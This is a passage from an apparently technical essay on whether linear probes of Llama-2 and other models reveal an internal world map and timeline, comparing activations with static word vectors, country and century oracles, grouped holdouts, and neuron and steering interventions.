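Adding the activations to the character-count regression would be more useful for New York City. Llama-2-7B's activations predict location there less accurately than character counts do, so the plain gap is negative. The activations may contain nothing beyond the spelling, or they may have lost most of the spelling but encode where some of the famous buildings are. The combined regression would distinguish these two cases.

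Conditional probing doesn't remove the old worry that the probe itself learns the task. Probes for a model's capabilities still mostly learn from task labels, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies*.

### Names without a vector

All of these calculations require testing every input on the same items, which is difficult when some names have no static vector. GloVe has a vector for at least one word in 85% of the place names, so Barenholtz's main comparison scores GloVe and the language models only on those names, with the original train–test split.

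This is fair to both inputs, but it describes an easier task than the one Gurnee and Tegmark set. Suppose that GloVe's probe had to answer for every place and predicted the mean whenever it had no vector. If the missing places have about the same mean and variance as the others, R² is a weighted average over the two groups:

$$R^2_{\text{all}} = 0.85 \times 0.50 + 0.15 \times 0 \approx 0.43$$

Llama-2's R² is 0.87 on the full set. Scoring both models on that set would widen the gap between Llama-2 and GloVe from 0.38 to about 0.45, and the share of Llama-2's score that GloVe matches would fall from 57% to 49%. The cut in unexplained variance would barely change, at 77%. The same weighting implies that Llama-2's R² is around 0.8 on the places GloVe cannot represent, though rounding makes this a loose estimate.

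Both versions are worth reporting. The result on the common items shows how much location information the word vectors contain for the names they cover, and the result on the full set shows how well the baseline would replace the model. The choice hardly matters for historical figures, because GloVe covers 98% of them.

Even the 85% figure overstates coverage, because it counts a name as covered if at least one of its words has a vector. For a lake with an unfamiliar name, the probe may receive only the vector for "lake". A fuller account would also give the share of names whose words all have vectors.

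### Choosing the layer and measuring uncertainty

A language model represents each name at many layers, while a set of static vectors has only one vector per name. Choosing the layer with the highest test score would unfairly favor the model, because that layer's lead over the others would be partly luck. Barenholtz avoided this by comparing ten layers on a held-back fifth of the training names and scoring only the best one on the test set. Where the number of components in the vectors matters, reducing the activations to 300 components provides a further check.

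Choosing the best layer on the test set inflates R² only slightly when there are thousands of test items. If the places were independent, the standard error of an R² of 0.88 would be about 0.003, and the best of ten equally good layers would score about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.004, above their average. With only 20 test cities, as in Barenholtz's first study, the same calculation gives a gain of about 0.08. Layers of one model share most of their errors, so the true gains would be smaller, but a small study could still produce a sizeable apparent advantage this way.

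However, places are not independent, which affects the uncertainty far more. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for comparing two models on the same items when the items come in related groups. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles such groups by resampling whole groups.

Barenholtz's intervals follow this approach. The procedure draws countries (or centuries) at random with replacement until it has as many as the test set contains, keeps all the items in each, and recalculates the difference between the two inputs' R². The interval is the middle 95% of the results from many such draws. Using the same draw for both inputs makes the difference vary less, because a country that is hard to predict from one input is often hard to predict from the other, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together.

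Grouping has a large effect on the standard error. For coordinates, the interval for Llama-2's lead over the entity vectors runs from 0.07 to 0.24, implying a standard error of about 0.043, compared with about 0.005 from the rough formula for independent items. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of items, the 5,984 test places provide about as much evidence on this question as a hundred independent ones would.

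Barenholtz's within-country and within-century intervals keep the fitted probes fixed, so they do not reflect how the results would vary with a different set of training names. For historical figures, there are also only 29 centuries to draw from, and the ancient ones add much of the variance because they are so far from the mean. Leaving a few of them out of a draw can change R² substantially even if the probe's errors stay the same size. The interval around the tie on year of death is therefore only a rough guide to how close the tie is.

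## What does the transformer's remaining advantage consist of?

Llama-2-7B's R² for coordinates is about 0.3 higher than that of the best averaged word vectors and about 0.1 higher than that of the entity vectors. This advantage could come from a more accurate map inside the model, or from better sorting of places into countries without any map. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the second possibility about their own probes.

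### A map made of country labels

They expect the model to have a nearly independent feature for each country, such as a direction in activation space that is active only for places in Sweden. A probe could weight each feature by the country's latitude and add them up. This would place every town at the centre of its country, and the resulting map would look good. But the model would have encoded only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from its labels.

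Take two towns from each of three countries:

| Town | Country | Latitude | Prediction from country features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiruna | Sweden | 68° | 62° |
| Malmö | Sweden | 56° | 62° |
| Trento | Italy | 46° | 42° |
| Palermo | Italy | 38° | 42° |
| Lodwar | Kenya | 3° | 1° |
| Nairobi | Kenya | −1° | 1° |

The squared errors sum to 112. Guessing the overall mean of 35° would give 3,980, so R² is 1 − 112/3,980 = 0.97, even though the features contain no latitudes. The same features would fit false latitudes just as well. If the labels put Sweden on the equator and Kenya in the Arctic, refitting the probe would swap two weights and give an R² of 0.97 again.

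This suggests a control that nobody seems to have run on the released places, which is to shuffle coordinates among countries, keeping each country's towns together, and train the probe on the shuffled coordinates. If the activations contain a direction for latitude as well as country features, the real coordinates should be easier to fit than the shuffled ones.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as being in Sweden. A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear probe can read off, such as latitude. To produce value-coding features, they trained a small network to work out the direction from one city to another among the 1,000 most populous US cities (Seattle is north-west of Denver,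 for example). Each pair appeared only once, so the network could not learn the layout from which cities occurred together. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities then predicted the locations of the others with an R² of 0.98.

Their definition of value coding isn't enough to decide the question for Llama-2, because the three-country example also meets it. In that example, a linear probe reads latitude from the country features with little error. They got stronger evidence by removing parts of the embeddings. Keeping only the directions that carry the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing just those directions lowered it to 22.4%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. That network needed coordinates to do its task, whereas a language model can predict a good deal of text about Malmö just from the fact that it is in Sweden.

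### What group membership alone would score

Barenholtz used a group oracle to test how well group membership alone predicts the real data. The oracle is given each test item's true country or century and predicts that group's mean in the training data. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude, 0.97 for longitude and 1.00 for year of death, compared with 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. A system that only sorted items by country or century could therefore match any of the published R² values for places or historical figures.

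R² also barely reflects accuracy within countries. Only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so predicting those differences perfectly could raise R² by at most 0.04. Barenholtz therefore also measured the within-group correlation between predictions and true values, after subtracting each group's mean from both. A predictor that uses only group membership scores 0 on this measure.

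| Input | Within continents (latitude / longitude) | Within countries (latitude / longitude) | Within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Country oracle | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0 | – |

Llama-2 orders places within a continent far better than GloVe does, but the oracle does better still, so knowing the country would be enough to explain Llama-2's advantage. Within countries, Llama-2's lead is statistically reliable, but its correlation of 0.35 accounts for only 12% of the variance in latitude. On the places they cover, the entity vectors reach 0.25 and 0.11, compared with 0.36 and 0.24 for Llama-2. Within centuries, the entity vectors score 0.14, slightly above Llama-2's 0.12.

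Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage lies mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Richer word associations could improve both, since places in one country share a language and institutions, and people of one century share events and vocabulary. The argument is much stronger for countries than for centuries.

### The century result is nearly true by construction

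The century is the year of death, rounded. If deaths are spread evenly over a hundred years, their variance within the century is 100²/12, or 833 square years (a standard deviation of 29 years). This variance is about 0.4% of the variance in the whole dataset, which covers nearly 3,000 years. Any system that gets better at predicting the year of death must therefore get better at predicting the century, however it does so.

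The spread is close to even because Gurnee and Tegmark took at most 350 people per decade. This limit mattered mainly in later periods. Barenholtz's counts imply more than 300 people per decade from 1151 onwards but only about 33 per decade before that. The early centuries add a lot to the total variance, which makes the share of variance within centuries even smaller.

The low correlations within centuries don't count against a timeline either. Suppose that a model has a true timeline and no notion of centuries, but that each person's position on it is the correct year plus random noise. Let $n$ be the variance of the noise and $w$ the variance within groups, both as shares of the total variance in death years. Then

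$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1+n}, \qquad r_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\frac{w}{w+n}}$$

Llama-2's R² of 0.78 implies that $n$ is 0.28. With $w$ at 0.004, the correlation within centuries should be 0.12, which is exactly what Barenholtz found. The same calculation predicts the results for GloVe and Pythia almost as well:

| Input | Within centuries: blurred timeline, observed | Within countries, latitude: blurred map, observed | Within countries, longitude: blurred map, observed |
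|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06, 0.05 | 0.19, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.34, 0.20 | 0.32, 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.48, 0.35 | 0.42, 0.23 |

Another of Barenholtz's tests has the same problem. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the person's true century raises R² from 0.78 to 0.94. This doesn't show that the predicted differences between people within a century are mostly uninformative, because averaging would also cancel the noise on a blurred timeline. The only remaining error would be the probe's tendency to pull its predictions towards the mean, and R² would be about 1 − 0.22² = 0.95.

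Feuerstein and colleagues found something similar with time axes in commercial text embeddings. When they split the newspaper dataset into shorter periods, the axis ordered the days less accurately. They attribute this to noise from daily topics, which matters more when the dates are close together.

### Countries are a better test

Countries are more informative because they are not slices of latitude or longitude. A model can store the fact that Malmö is in Sweden without storing anything about where Sweden is. In the table above, all three inputs order places within countries less well than a map with random errors and the same R² would. Their R² must therefore come partly from something shared by all the places in a country.

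GloVe falls furthest short, with about a third of the expected correlation. Llama-2 has nearly three quarters of it for latitude and just over half for longitude. Llama-2 sorts places into countries more accurately than GloVe, and by this measure it is also more like a map. The calculation is rough because it assumes that errors are unrelated to country. If neighbouring places share some of their error, a real map would show even higher correlations within countries, and every input would fall further short.

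A map can also be coarse without containing any country features. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the strongest components of the word vectors are waves that vary slowly across the map. A probe that relied on the first few waves would place Sweden and Kenya well apart but would barely separate Malmö from Kiruna. Its predictions would change gradually across borders instead of jumping, as they would with country features.

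### Taking the country out of the activations

Barenholtz also tried to remove group membership from the activations, using the same method as for the static vectors but with codes for countries for places and codes for centuries for historical figures. For places, this amounts to subtracting the country's average activation from each place's activation. The procedure removed a fifth to a quarter of the activations' variance for places and less than 4% for historical figures. A new probe then had an R² of 0.01 or less for every target in both transformers.

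Even a perfect map would fail this test. Suppose one number in each activation is the town's exact latitude. Subtracting the country averages leaves +6 for Kiruna, −6 for Malmö, +4 for Trento and −4 for Palermo. This removes the information that Sweden is north of Italy, so a probe can at best explain the variance within countries. In general, R² after the removal can't exceed about 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude or 0.004 for year of death, so a score close to zero was guaranteed.

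The within-group correlations were not guaranteed, and for places they rose:

| Model | Within countries, before (latitude / longitude) | Within countries, after | Within centuries, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.10, 0.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.12, 0.13 |

These correlations are consistent with the tiny R² values. A correlation of 0.55 explains 30% of the variance within countries, and 30% of 0.04 is 0.012.

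They probably rose because the original probe was fitted mainly to differences between countries, which made up about 96% of the variance it had to explain. Weights that helped to separate Sweden from Kenya could improve its fit even if they scattered Swedish towns. Once the differences between countries were removed, the new probe could be fitted to the positions of towns within each country, using information that was already in the activations.

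If the activations encoded only country membership, the remainder would contain no information about location and the correlation would be close to zero. It is not close to zero for either model, so both encode more than country membership. The remainder could still encode membership of a smaller region, such as a state. For example, subtracting a country's average does not remove "Iowa" from "Iowa's Dallas County". Large countries also dominate the correlation because their places are the most spread out, so a feature for being in California would raise it a good deal.

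Part of the ordering overlaps with word associations. When Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond group membership, Llama-2's correlations within countries fell to 0.46 and 0.39, and its correlation within centuries fell from 0.13 to 0.03. Removing random directions with the same share of the variance left the three correlations at 0.54, 0.52 and 0.13. Averaged word vectors can therefore linearly predict less than half of the ordering within countries but nearly all of the weak ordering within centuries.

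Barenholtz does not report how well a new probe performs when fitted to GloVe's vectors after removing the country averages. GloVe's original correlation of 0.06 may understate what its vectors contain, as Pythia's 0.20 did, so the size of the transformers' lead in ordering places within countries is unknown.

### Inside a single country

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for US places avoid the problem of country membership, because every place is in the same country. Their R² was 0.80 for Llama-2-7B and 0.86 for the 70B model. An R² of 0.80 requires a correlation of about 0.89 between predicted and true positions, far higher than the 0.35 and 0.23 for the world probe within countries. The US probe was trained on about 24,000 places, and all its weights could be fitted to them.

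This is good evidence that Llama-2 encodes much more than the country, at least for the United States. But the membership argument also applies to states, since the model could have a feature for each one. States are small compared with the country, so state averages would probably give a high R² too. There is also no score for static vectors on these places, so we don't know how much of the 0.80 word associations could explain.

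Language models also lose accuracy at finer scales when they answer geography questions. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, a pair of coordinates and asked which city was there. The models got the country right 59% to 97% of the time, the state or province 26% to 73%, and the city 1% to 23%. When they got the city wrong, they still got the country right 80% of the time.

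Some of the models' mistakes look like inferences from the country alone. When asked about directions between cities, models placed Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, perhaps because Canada is north of the United States. Toronto is actually farther south, at 43.7° north compared with Portland's 45.5°. The models answered correctly once Truong and colleagues included the coordinates in the question.

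These results show only what the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and the city task asks for a name given coordinates, which is the reverse of what a probe does. Someone with an excellent mental map might still be unable to name a town of 20,000 people from its latitude and longitude. The Toronto mistake is more informative, because even a rough estimate of latitude would often be enough to answer that question correctly, but it comes from a set of only 22 questions.

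### Leaving out whole countries

Random test splits cannot distinguish a map from a set of labels, because the training data includes other towns from every country. A grouped holdout leaves one whole group out of the training data. In the three-country example, if Italy were left out, the Italian feature would never appear in training and would get no weight. The probe would then put both Trento and Palermo at 31.5°, the average of Sweden and Kenya. A probe based on a true latitude direction would place them correctly.

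Gurnee and Tegmark left out one group at a time and measured proximity error. An entity's proximity error is the share of entities whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. The table gives the averages for Llama-2-70B.

| Dataset | Group left out | Error with the group in training | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
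| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The random score of 0.5 is an easy baseline to beat for these errors, because always guessing the middle does better. If true positions and predictions are spread evenly along a line, always guessing the midpoint gives an error of 0.375. On an evenly filled disc, it gives about 0.29. The error of 0.164 for countries is lower than both of these figures, but the error of 0.433 for New York's boroughs is higher than both.

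So the probe does learn something about a country it has never seen, which it could not do if each country had a completely separate feature. Plots of the predictions show that the probe tends to put an unseen country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned the layout and the probe has memorized how to convert it into degrees. They acknowledge that the model may instead have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that don't follow national borders. A feature for Slavic-speaking places, for example, would move the predicted location of an unseen Poland towards its neighbours.

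### Leaving out continents and periods

Barenholtz left out larger groups and calculated a single R² from the pooled predictions for all of them. The groups were five continents for places and five periods, with about the same number of people in each, for historical figures.

| Input | Latitude, continents left out | Longitude, continents left out | Year of death, periods left out |
|---|---|---|---|
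| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Entity vectors | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

No input generalizes well across continents. But a negative R² is less serious here than usual, because zero is the score for predicting the mean of all the places, which can't be calculated from the training data. A probe with no information would predict the mean of the four groups it was trained on. With five groups of equal size, that mean is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as far from the left-out group's mean as the overall mean is. The squared distance is 1.56 times as large, so R² would be about −0.56 if nearly all the variance were between groups.

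By that standard, the longitude scores are still poor. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude is 152.5°, which puts a typical American town at around 60° east, near the eastern edge of Iran and close to the average longitude of the other continents. But for year of death, every input beats the uninformed guess. Llama-2 leads GloVe by 0.30, about the same as its lead of 0.28 with random splits, so the transformer's advantage on dates doesn't depend on having other people from the same period in the training set.

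The entity vectors nearly tie with Llama-2 on year of death with random splits but fall behind it when whole periods are missing from the probe's training data, scoring −0.27. This may be because of the links they learned from. A link to Wikipedia's article on the year 1321 helps the probe predict a date only if it has seen other people with links to that year or nearby years. This would make the entity vectors' timeline more like a set of labels than Llama-2's is.

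### Reconciling the holdouts

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes lost some accuracy on missing countries and almost none on missing centuries, while Barenholtz's failed on missing continents. Model size does not explain the difference, because Llama-2-7B, the model Barenholtz used, had a proximity error of 0.170 on missing countries, nearly the same as the 70B model's.

Proximity error depends only on rank, while R² depends on the size of the error in degrees. A probe that gets the direction right but the distance wrong can therefore do fairly well on proximity error and terribly on R².

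The size and position of the gap matter as well. Without Poland, a probe still has Germany, Czechia and Ukraine to go by, and can interpolate. Without the Americas, it has almost no examples from the western third of the map and must extrapolate. Historical periods show the difference most clearly, because some have training data on both sides and others on only one:

| Period left out | GloVe, median error (years) | Llama-2-7B, median error (years) |
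|---|---|---|
| 935 BC–1150 | 644 | 509 |
| 1151–1385 | 174 | 133 |
| 1386–1599 | 156 | 108 |
| 1600–1814 | 183 | 97 |
| 1815–2021 | 398 | 337 |

With random splits, the median errors over all periods are 174 years for GloVe and 101 for Llama-2. Both inputs do about as well on the three middle periods, which fits the tiny drop in performance that Gurnee and Tegmark found for missing centuries. But the middle of the range is easy to predict. For 1386–1599, always guessing the mean of the other periods would be off by only about a century. The result for 1600–1814 is better evidence, because guessing the mean would be off by more than 300 years.

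Both inputs give poor predictions at the ends of the range. The typical person in the last period died around 1918, so an error of 337 years puts their death in about 1580, although the training data ran to 1814. Feuerstein and colleagues found the same problem with text embeddings. Their time axes ordered dates well between the examples that defined the axes but failed on earlier or later dates. They concluded that the axes follow gradual changes in what texts are about, not a universal scale of time.

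Extrapolation doesn't explain all the errors. Asia lies between Europe and Oceania, but Llama-2's median longitude error for Asia is still 70° when that continent is left out. A continent is apparently too wide a gap to interpolate across.

A model may still encode a map even if a probe fails on held-out places or dates. A linear probe can extend a pattern beyond its training data only if the model's coordinates keep changing at the same rate per degree or year. If position is stored as waves, as Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts, a probe fitted to one part of a wave can make large errors on the rest. Longitude is also circular, so training a probe without the Americas gives it no basis for placing them at −90° rather than 270°.

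Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model has something between labels and a map: a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place represented as a mixture of the nearest ones. With such a mesh, a probe could use nearby points to estimate the position of a country missing from its training data. It could not place a continent if it had never seen most of the points there.

Towns on either side of a border would help distinguish these possibilities. Strasbourg, in France, is across the Rhine from Kehl, in Germany. A probe that relied on country features would pull the two towns towards the centres of their countries, which are more than 4° of latitude apart, while a probe reading a map or a fine mesh would put them in almost the same place. Llama-2's typical error of about 3° in latitude is too large for one pair to distinguish the possibilities, but averaging over hundreds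 of border towns would show whether the predictions jump at the border. Nobody seems to have published this test.

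## What does the remaining margin entitle one to conclude?

When a probe does better on a model's activations than on a simpler input, the simpler input is not enough to explain the score, but the result doesn't show which of the many differences between the two inputs does explain it. The table lists the minimum one can conclude from beating each baseline, and what remains open.

| Baseline beaten | Narrowest conclusion | What remains uncontrolled or open |
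|---|---|---|
| Noise | The activations carry some information related to the target | Nearly everything, since the tokens of the name could be the whole source |
| Bag of tokens | The activations offer a linear probe more than one weight per token could | Word order, combinations of tokens, knowledge from training, dimension |
| Untrained network of the same size | Training contributed to the score | Architecture and dimension match, but the effects of corpus, objective, trained embeddings and trained layers are mixed together |
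| Averaged input embeddings | The layers contributed to the score | Corpus, objective and dimension match, but joining tokens, recognizing the entity and retrieving facts are mixed together |
| Averaged word vectors | The activations hold more linearly readable information than these particular vectors do | Corpus, objective, architecture, context, and dimension unless someone matches it |
| Entity vectors | Identifying the entity and looking up these particular associations would not be enough | Corpus, objective, architecture, dimension, and the identities and links that only the entity vectors receive |
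| Group oracle | The activations locate items more finely than the group does | Membership of smaller groups, such as states or decades |

Llama-2-7B performs worse than the group oracle on both places and historical figures. This is not evidence against a map, because the oracle is given the country or century, which the model has to infer.

Barenholtz warns that the comparison with static vectors cannot separate the effects of corpus size, training objective, architecture, context and dimension. Cutting the activations to 300 components controls for dimension. Context matters less than it might seem, because the model's input is only the name, so each token's only context is the rest of the name. GloVe was trained on 6 billion words and Word2Vec on about 100 billion, while Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, over 300 times as much text as GloVe. Training GloVe on the same text as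 one of the Pythia models would remove this difference, and any remaining margin would have to come from how the model learns and processes text.

### The deflationary argument

The case against reading a map into the probe's success goes roughly like this:

1. A linear probe predicts coordinates and dates from Llama-2's activations, even for names that were not in the probe's training data.
2. The same kind of probe also does well on static vectors, which record only which words and articles occur together.
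3. A score that associations alone can produce does not show that a model has anything more than associations.
4. So the probe's success does not show that Llama-2 has a map or a timeline.

Using the entity vectors, Barenholtz drew the same sort of map as Gurnee and Tegmark and got a blurred version of the same layout. This is a good answer to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which takes the clear layout of Gurnee and Tegmark's maps as a sign that the representations "go beyond mere statistical associations".

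The conclusion is about the strength of some evidence, which one can write as odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{map} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{associations} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{map})}{P(\text{associations})} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{map})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{associations})}$$

To use invented numbers, suppose someone in 2023 thought a high score was 90% likely if the model had a map and 10% likely if it had only associations. The score would then multiply the odds of a map by nine. Learning that a lookup table of associations reaches an R² of 0.8 might raise the 10% to 60%, and the score would then multiply the odds by only 1.5. This kind of argument can lower the multiplier to about 1, at which point the score would not be evidence either way. The score would count against a map only if it were less likely with a map than without one, and nobody has given a reason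 to think it is.

Barenholtz stops at step 4, and writes that the models' advantage could come from a more sophisticated encoding of associations or from something of a different kind. Altmeyer and colleagues do not deny that there is a map either. They dispute the claim that such patterns are evidence of artificial general intelligence, which Gurnee and Tegmark did not make.

They support the third premise with simpler models whose internal numbers also track something in the world. In one example, they computed the first two principal components of the daily yields of US Treasury bonds of every maturity. These closely followed the average yield and the gap between ten-year and three-month yields, which economists use to judge where the economy is heading. But the average and the gap are just sums and differences of the inputs, so this example has the same weakness as their map from an untrained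 network. Another example is closer to the case of place names, because the input is text and the target is a number that the text need not contain. They probed a language model that other researchers had trained to classify central bankers' statements by whether they favoured higher or lower interest rates. The probes predicted inflation and bond yields from the model's activations, and tended to do better in later layers.

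Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, went further in a newsletter post soon after Gurnee and Tegmark's paper appeared. He had little doubt about their results, but wrote that correlating cities' locations with what people say about them is "no substitute for a map". If he meant only that the correlation does not prove there is a map, his claim is the same as step 4. But he went on to treat the model as having correlations *instead of* a map, which does not follow from any of the premises.

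Marcus's separate reason was that the published figure puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean. But the probe made those predictions, and a probe that minimizes squared error will predict a point between the candidate locations when an activation is ambiguous. If the activation leaves it unclear whether "Boston" is the city in Massachusetts, at 71° west, or the town in Lincolnshire, at about 0°, the prediction with the lowest expected error is halfway between them, in the Atlantic. The model could therefore encode two plausible locations and none in the ocean. Marcus also doubted that language models did any better than older methods, but the comparison on matched items has since shown that Llama-2 does.

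The post also quotes Ernest Davis, who proposed asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic and one that it places correctly. If the model uses the decoded positions, its answer should be wrong in the same way. Davis was willing to bet at very long odds that it would not be. A match would be strong evidence that the model uses those positions, while a mismatch would be weaker evidence against it because the error might come from the probe alone. Davis also complained that the "model" treats longitude as a line from −180° to 180° without wrapping around, but this is due to the labels used to train the probe. A probe trained on latitude and longitude will produce a flat map, whereas jacob_drori got a globe from another Llama model by training on three-dimensional positions.

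### Running the argument the other way

Ordinary word vectors also come from text about the world, so if Wikipedia2Vec may have learned some geography, they may have too. A sceptic assumes that word vectors have no map and infers that a score they can reach does not demonstrate one. Someone who thinks such a score does demonstrate a map will infer that word vectors have a crude one too. Both inferences are valid, but the two sides disagree about what counts as a map, and more baselines will not resolve that.

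The theory of Karkada and colleagues supports both sides. Word co-occurrence explains the geometry, as sceptics argue, but a hidden variable such as the time of year explains the co-occurrence. Recovering that variable from text is a way of learning about the world, even if the method only counts words. Karkada and colleagues also cite findings that language models learn simple word correlations before more complicated ones, and suggest that the models build what they learn later on those simple correlations. In that case, Llama-2's map and GloVe's would both originate in simple correlations, and the margin would measure how much Llama-2 had refined the map.

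Another reply is that different mechanisms can produce equal scores. A table of entity vectors has no vector for a name it does not list, whereas Llama-2 produces an activation for any text, including an invented place name. Researchers can therefore test the model on names that the table lacks. Barenholtz proposes testing items whose described location or date differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. Researchers could also tell the model that the invented village of Arvel lies north of the invented village of Bossay, and then swap the two names. Both versions contain the same words, so averaged word vectors cannot distinguish them. If the decoded latitudes also swapped, associations with the individual words could not explain the change.

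The margin may also matter more than the rise in R² suggests. On places, Llama-2-7B's R² is only slightly higher than that of the entity vectors, but its median error is less than a third of theirs. If one draws a circle around each place's true position, just large enough to contain half of the predictions, the circle for Llama-2 has about a tenth of the area. That difference matters if one wants to know whether the model can be used to distinguish Spain from Poland. It does not show that the model has a different kind of representation, because better associations would also shrink the circle. Barenholtz therefore asks researchers to report both the size of an advantage and its kind.

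### Information and use

None of this shows whether the model uses the information. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it lets the system behave robustly with respect to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto that its owner can only use to soak up spilled milk carries information about the streets but fails the second condition.

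Yetman defines information as the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Any input with a reliably positive R² on new names, including GloVe, therefore meets the first condition. R² provides no evidence about the other three conditions, even when it is high.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that the first condition is easy to meet because the statistics of language resemble the layout of the world. If a model's activations mirror those statistics, they will also mirror the world, even if only the match with the statistics helps the model predict text. Williams therefore asks whether later processing is sensitive to the structure, and whether the model's success depends on how well the structure matches the world. Answering either question requires changing the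 activations and measuring the effect.

### Changing single neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark did this with individual neurons in Llama-2-7B. They looked for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's weights. One of them, neuron 3610 in layer 19, correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. Holding the neuron at different values could change the predicted decade for all three works they show, which are a song, a film and a book.

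The control was to make the same changes to nine other neurons in the layer. It is fairly weak, because a neuron picked at random is unlikely to have much to do with digits. Neurons that affect numbers but have no connection with dates would have been better.

They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten tokens in a sample of Wikipedia articles for which the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, most of these were codes for types of climate. In the worst case the loss rose by 2.1, so the probability of the correct code fell to about an eighth of its original value. For the other space neuron, five of the ten were the word "Europe". For neuron 3610, only two were digits of a year, and most of the rest were words in the titles of songs and albums.

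The two space neurons seem to matter for geography. But a list of ten worst cases could be made for any neuron, and Gurnee and Tegmark do not report one for control neurons. Climate type and continent are also coarse facts about a region, so a model with labels for regions and no map could use these neurons in the same way.

### Pushing a city towards its true position

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited whole activations in the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They trained a probe to predict coordinates, then repeatedly adjusted a city's activation to move the probe's prediction towards or away from the city's true position.

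They first measured the effect with a classifier trained to name a city's country from the last layer. Moving the earlier activation towards the city's true position improved the classifier's accuracy, moving it away reduced accuracy, and random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not enough to change the answer. However, this classifier is a second probe. An edit to the residual stream in the middle of the network stays in the sum that reaches the last layer, so the classifier could detect it even if no later layer had used it.

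Their second test avoids this problem by using the model's own prediction of the next word, after prompts that gave a city and ended "is located in the country of". They edited the activation for the city's name at layer 12. Accuracy rose by 0.0018 after 80 steps towards the city's true position, and fell by 0.50, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from it. The model had therefore been getting about half of the countries wrong before the edits. This counts against Chen and colleagues' suggestion that better coordinates could not help much because the model was already close to the best it could do.

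The sizes of the edits may explain the difference. Take a linear probe with weights $w$ that predicts one coordinate $y$ from an activation $h$, with error $e = y - w \cdot h$. A step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of the squared error changes the error to

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - k)\,e_t \quad \text{(towards)}, \qquad e_{t+1} = (1 + k)\,e_t \quad \text{(away)}, \qquad k = 2\eta \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Steps towards the true position shrink as the error does, so together they move the prediction by no more than the original error, while steps away keep growing. If $k$ is 0.05, 80 steps towards the target remove 98% of the error, and 80 steps away multiply it by 50. The edit away from the target is then almost 50 times as large as the edit towards it, and an edit of that size could ruin the prediction whatever the direction meant. A random edit of the same length would show whether size alone explains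 the damage, but Chen and colleagues do not report one for this test. The tiny improvement from steps towards the target is safer evidence, and it suggests that the direction matters very little to the model's answer.

### Steering dates

The evidence for dates is better. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions in Llama-2-13B that track six properties, including year of death, latitude and longitude. They trained their regression on the model's own answers to questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?", not on the true values. A few directions were enough to predict most of the properties well, while controls with shuffled labels or random vectors had no predictive power.

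They then added varying amounts of each direction to the activations of new entities and asked the question again. For Popper, who was born in 1902, adding one of the birth-year directions moved the model's answer in steps from 1880 to 2012, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the amount added and the year given. Other directions worked less smoothly, and one produced the year 1619 at several settings. An orderly progression of dates is still much more informative than a fall in accuracy, because damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such a progression.

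*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* went further with Llama-2-7B. Its method, the Manifold Probe, does not assume that the model stores the date itself. It searches for whichever smooth functions of the date, $f(z)$, a linear probe can predict best from the activations $x$:

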